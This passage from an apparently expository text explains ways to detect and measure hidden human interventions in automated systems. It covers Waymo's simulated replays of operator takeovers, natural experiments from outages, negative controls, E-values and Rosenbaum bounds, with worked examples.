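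2. Run the software version that was in the car at the time, and simulate the next few seconds of driving.
3. Check whether the simulated car would have overlapped with the recorded position of anyone else.
4. If so, simulate how that person would have reacted to the car's different movements, and check again.
5. If the two still touch, estimate how severe the contact would have been.

The data contain 20 actual contacts, including one from a smaller set of trips with no operator. The replay predicted another 27 that operators had prevented, more than half of the total, and a crash count would have left them out. Five of the eight most serious events, those that set off an airbag or would have, occurred only in simulation. Other road users made errors in nearly all of the events, so the total does not measure software failures alone.

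There must have been over 27,000 takeovers, and more than 99.9% of them led to no simulated contact. Counting every takeover as a rescue would therefore have overstated the number of prevented contacts a thousandfold.

By the same figures, if the simulator wrongly cleared just one takeover in 1,000, it missed at least 27 contacts, as many as it found. It can also predict contacts that would not have happened. Waymo's model gave other road users a single fixed response to each situation, although real people vary in how fast they react. In one case, a driver was coming the wrong way at night. The researchers assumed he was too impaired or tired to swerve, and in the simulation he hit the stationary Waymo car at 29 miles an hour.

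*Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) acknowledges that the results depend on correctly predicting how people would have reacted. Waymo uses a closed course to check that its simulated cars brake like real ones, but this can't show how someone else on a public road would have responded. Waymo also built the reaction models itself and treats them as proprietary. A replay can evaluate only recorded interventions, so it would not reveal a remote operator's advice to a car if the log omitted it.

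### Strikes, outages and shift changes

Sometimes an outside event removes human help without anyone planning an experiment. The software fault at the Allegheny County hotline was a natural experiment, and the rotation of bail judges was in effect another.

Suppose clerks at a parcel depot redirect parcels that the sorting software has sent the wrong way, without recording that they did so. For one week, a fault disables the screens they use to do this. A second depot uses the same software, but its screens keep working.

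| Lost parcels per 1,000 | Week before | Week of the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Depot where clerks lost their screens | 2 | 11 |
| Other depot | 2 | 3 |

Losses at the first depot rose by nine per 1,000. Judging by the other depot, they would probably have risen by one anyway, so the clerks' absence accounts for the other eight. The clerks were therefore probably rescuing eight parcels per 1,000 in the week before the fault. The software must have been misdirecting about ten per 1,000, of which the clerks caught about 80%.

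This calculation assumes that losses at both depots would have changed by the same amount if the screens had kept working. The calculation would be wrong if the fault had also damaged the sorting software. Strikes are harder to interpret than outages because people know about them in advance. Managers fill in for the strikers, customers send fewer parcels, and the company may put off difficult work until the strike ends.

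Shift changes and staff sickness cause smaller disruptions but happen more often. A company could compare crashes on days when two of its ten control room operators were ill with crashes on days when all ten were present. It should exclude days when managers brought in extra staff, because the managers probably expected trouble. Even a fair comparison only shows the effect of having more operators. To calculate the effect of each intervention, the company would also need to know how many interventions the operators made.

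Companies can create milder disruptions themselves. Feng and colleagues suggest that future research on monitoring consider *encouragement designs*, which randomly assign a prompt instead of the action itself. Suppose a company reminds half of its supervisors, chosen at random, to check an agent's work, without stopping the others from checking. The reminded supervisors check 50% of runs, compared with 20% for the others, and mistakes reach customers in 3.5% of their runs instead of 5%. If the reminder has no other effect, the 30 extra checks per 100 runs keep 1.5 mistakes from reaching customers, or one for every 20 extra checks.

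### Change points, residuals and negative controls

An analyst with only past data can look for patterns that the automation doesn't explain. A *change point* is a moment when the data start to behave differently, and the CUSUM chart is one way to find it. If a program's error rate drops on a Monday when its software hasn't changed, she should check whether someone started work that day. Other possible signs of intervention include bunching, which exposed Colombia's altered scores, and a flight's risk rising and then falling.

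A *residual* is the difference between a recorded value and the value a model predicts. If a program always gives the same answer to the same inputs, the analyst can rerun the same version on the stored inputs. Any difference from the recorded answer means that someone edited the answer or the record of the inputs or settings is incomplete. Rerunning the program won't reveal altered inputs, and most of the Colombian scores were changed by altering inputs.

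Residuals can also reveal hidden labour. If a company claims that software handles every order, its spending on contractors shouldn't rise and fall with the number of orders. If it does, contractors are probably handling some orders, although they might be answering customers' calls instead.

A *negative control* is an outcome that the system can't affect but that a suspected hidden influence can. Suppose reported dosing errors drop by 30% after a hospital introduces a program that recommends doses. The program can't stop patients from falling out of bed, but reported falls also drop by 25% over the same period. The hospital may have hired more nurses, or staff may have become less willing to report incidents. If the hidden influence reduced both kinds of report by 25%, the program reduced dosing errors by only about 7%, because 0.75 × 0.93 is about 0.70. But the hidden influence may not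 have affected both equally.

Epidemiologists have used the same idea to study flu vaccines. Vaccinated older people were less likely to die even before flu season began, when the vaccine could not yet have protected them from flu, so they must have been healthier to begin with.

Negative controls are good at exposing broad influences such as staffing, but they miss targeted ones. If a pharmacist began correcting doses on her own initiative, she would reduce dosing errors but not falls. An analyst who saw no change in falls could then wrongly attribute the whole reduction in errors to the program.

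### Sensitivity analysis

If an analyst can't find or rule out a hidden influence, she can calculate how strong it would have to be to change her conclusion. Suppose patients on wards without the dosing program are twice as likely to suffer a dosing injury as patients on wards with it, a *risk ratio* of 2. Unlogged checks by pharmacists might explain the difference, if pharmacists make them more often on the wards that use the program.

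The *E-value* measures how strong such an influence would have to be. It considers two links, both expressed as risk ratios. In this example, the first, *a*, is how many times as common unchecked prescriptions are on the wards without the program. The second, *b*, is how many times as likely an injury is when nobody checks. An unmeasured influence can produce a risk ratio of at most

*ab* ÷ (*a* + *b* − 1)

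Setting *a* and *b* equal and solving for the value that produces the observed risk ratio, RR, gives

E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

For a risk ratio of 2, this is 2 + √2, or about 3.41. If both links are weaker than 3.41, the unlogged checks can't explain the whole difference between the wards. One link can be weaker if the other is stronger. For example, links of 2.5 and 6 are also just enough to explain it.

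So an E-value of 3.41 may be falsely reassuring. If pharmacists catch 99% of mistakes, as at Mill Street, a patient is 100 times as likely to be injured when nobody checks. Unchecked prescriptions could then explain the whole difference if they were only about twice as common on the wards without the program. If pharmacists catch half of mistakes, differences in checking could never explain all of it.

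In the example of drivers on icy roads, the crude risk ratio for an accident when the driver took over was about 3.4, which gives an E-value of 6.3. Ice made an accident ten times as likely and was 36 times as common on trips when the driver took over. Both ratios exceed 6.3, so ice was more than strong enough to explain the apparent danger of taking over.

Analysts use *Rosenbaum bounds* to answer a similar question about matched pairs. Suppose an analyst pairs agent runs that are alike in every recorded way, except that a supervisor watched only one of them. In 50 pairs, exactly one of the two runs caused harm, and in 35 of those it was the unsupervised run. If supervision had no effect and supervisors chose between the paired runs at random, the unsupervised run would be the harmful one in at least 35 of the 50 pairs about 0.3% of the time.

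But supervisors may have had unrecorded reasons for choosing which runs to watch. The analyst uses Γ (gamma) for the largest factor by which those reasons could multiply the odds that a particular run in a pair was the supervised one. If supervision had no effect, chance could produce the result up to about 3% of the time at Γ = 1.25, and up to about 10% at Γ = 1.5. Her evidence that supervision helps therefore holds up if the hidden bias is small, but not if it is moderate.

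Srivastava and Sah recommend Rosenbaum's approach for testing their risk formula on incident databases. It would show how easily a hidden influence could change the results, but neither it nor the E-value can show whether such an influence exists. Showing that requires other evidence, such as a rota, a witness or an experiment.

### Which methods find which interventions

The methods work best together. An audit can find examples of an intervention, capture–recapture can estimate how many more there were, and an experiment or replay can measure the interventions' effects.

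| Kind of intervention | Methods that can find it | Methods that can estimate its extent or effect | What they often miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue | Telemetry compared with system logs; direct observation | Capture–recapture; withholding help where safe; simulated replay; outages | Early actions that prevent a failure from starting |
| Override | Stored recommendations compared with final decisions; process mining | Shadow running; random assignment of permission to override | Informal changes that avoid the override button |
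| Silent change | Access records; recalculation from stored inputs; change points; the bunching test | Capture–recapture with independent audits | False inputs that look ordinary |
| Hidden labour | Payroll, rotas and response times | Withholding help; strikes and outages | Help from customers or unpaid users |

The test for the controlled variable can also show that someone or something is holding a result steady, but not what kind of intervention is responsible.

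None of these methods can recover a reason that the person never wrote down and has since forgotten. They also can't establish what would have happened in one particular case, because a replay gives only a prediction and an experiment gives only an average over many cases.

These methods also cannot detect help that never varies and leaves no trace. For example, a technician who throws away damp reagent before the laboratory robot starts may not think of this as an intervention, so she won't report it. If she never misses a day, the data contain no change point and no natural experiment. To discover her help, someone would have to watch her work or run the robot without her.
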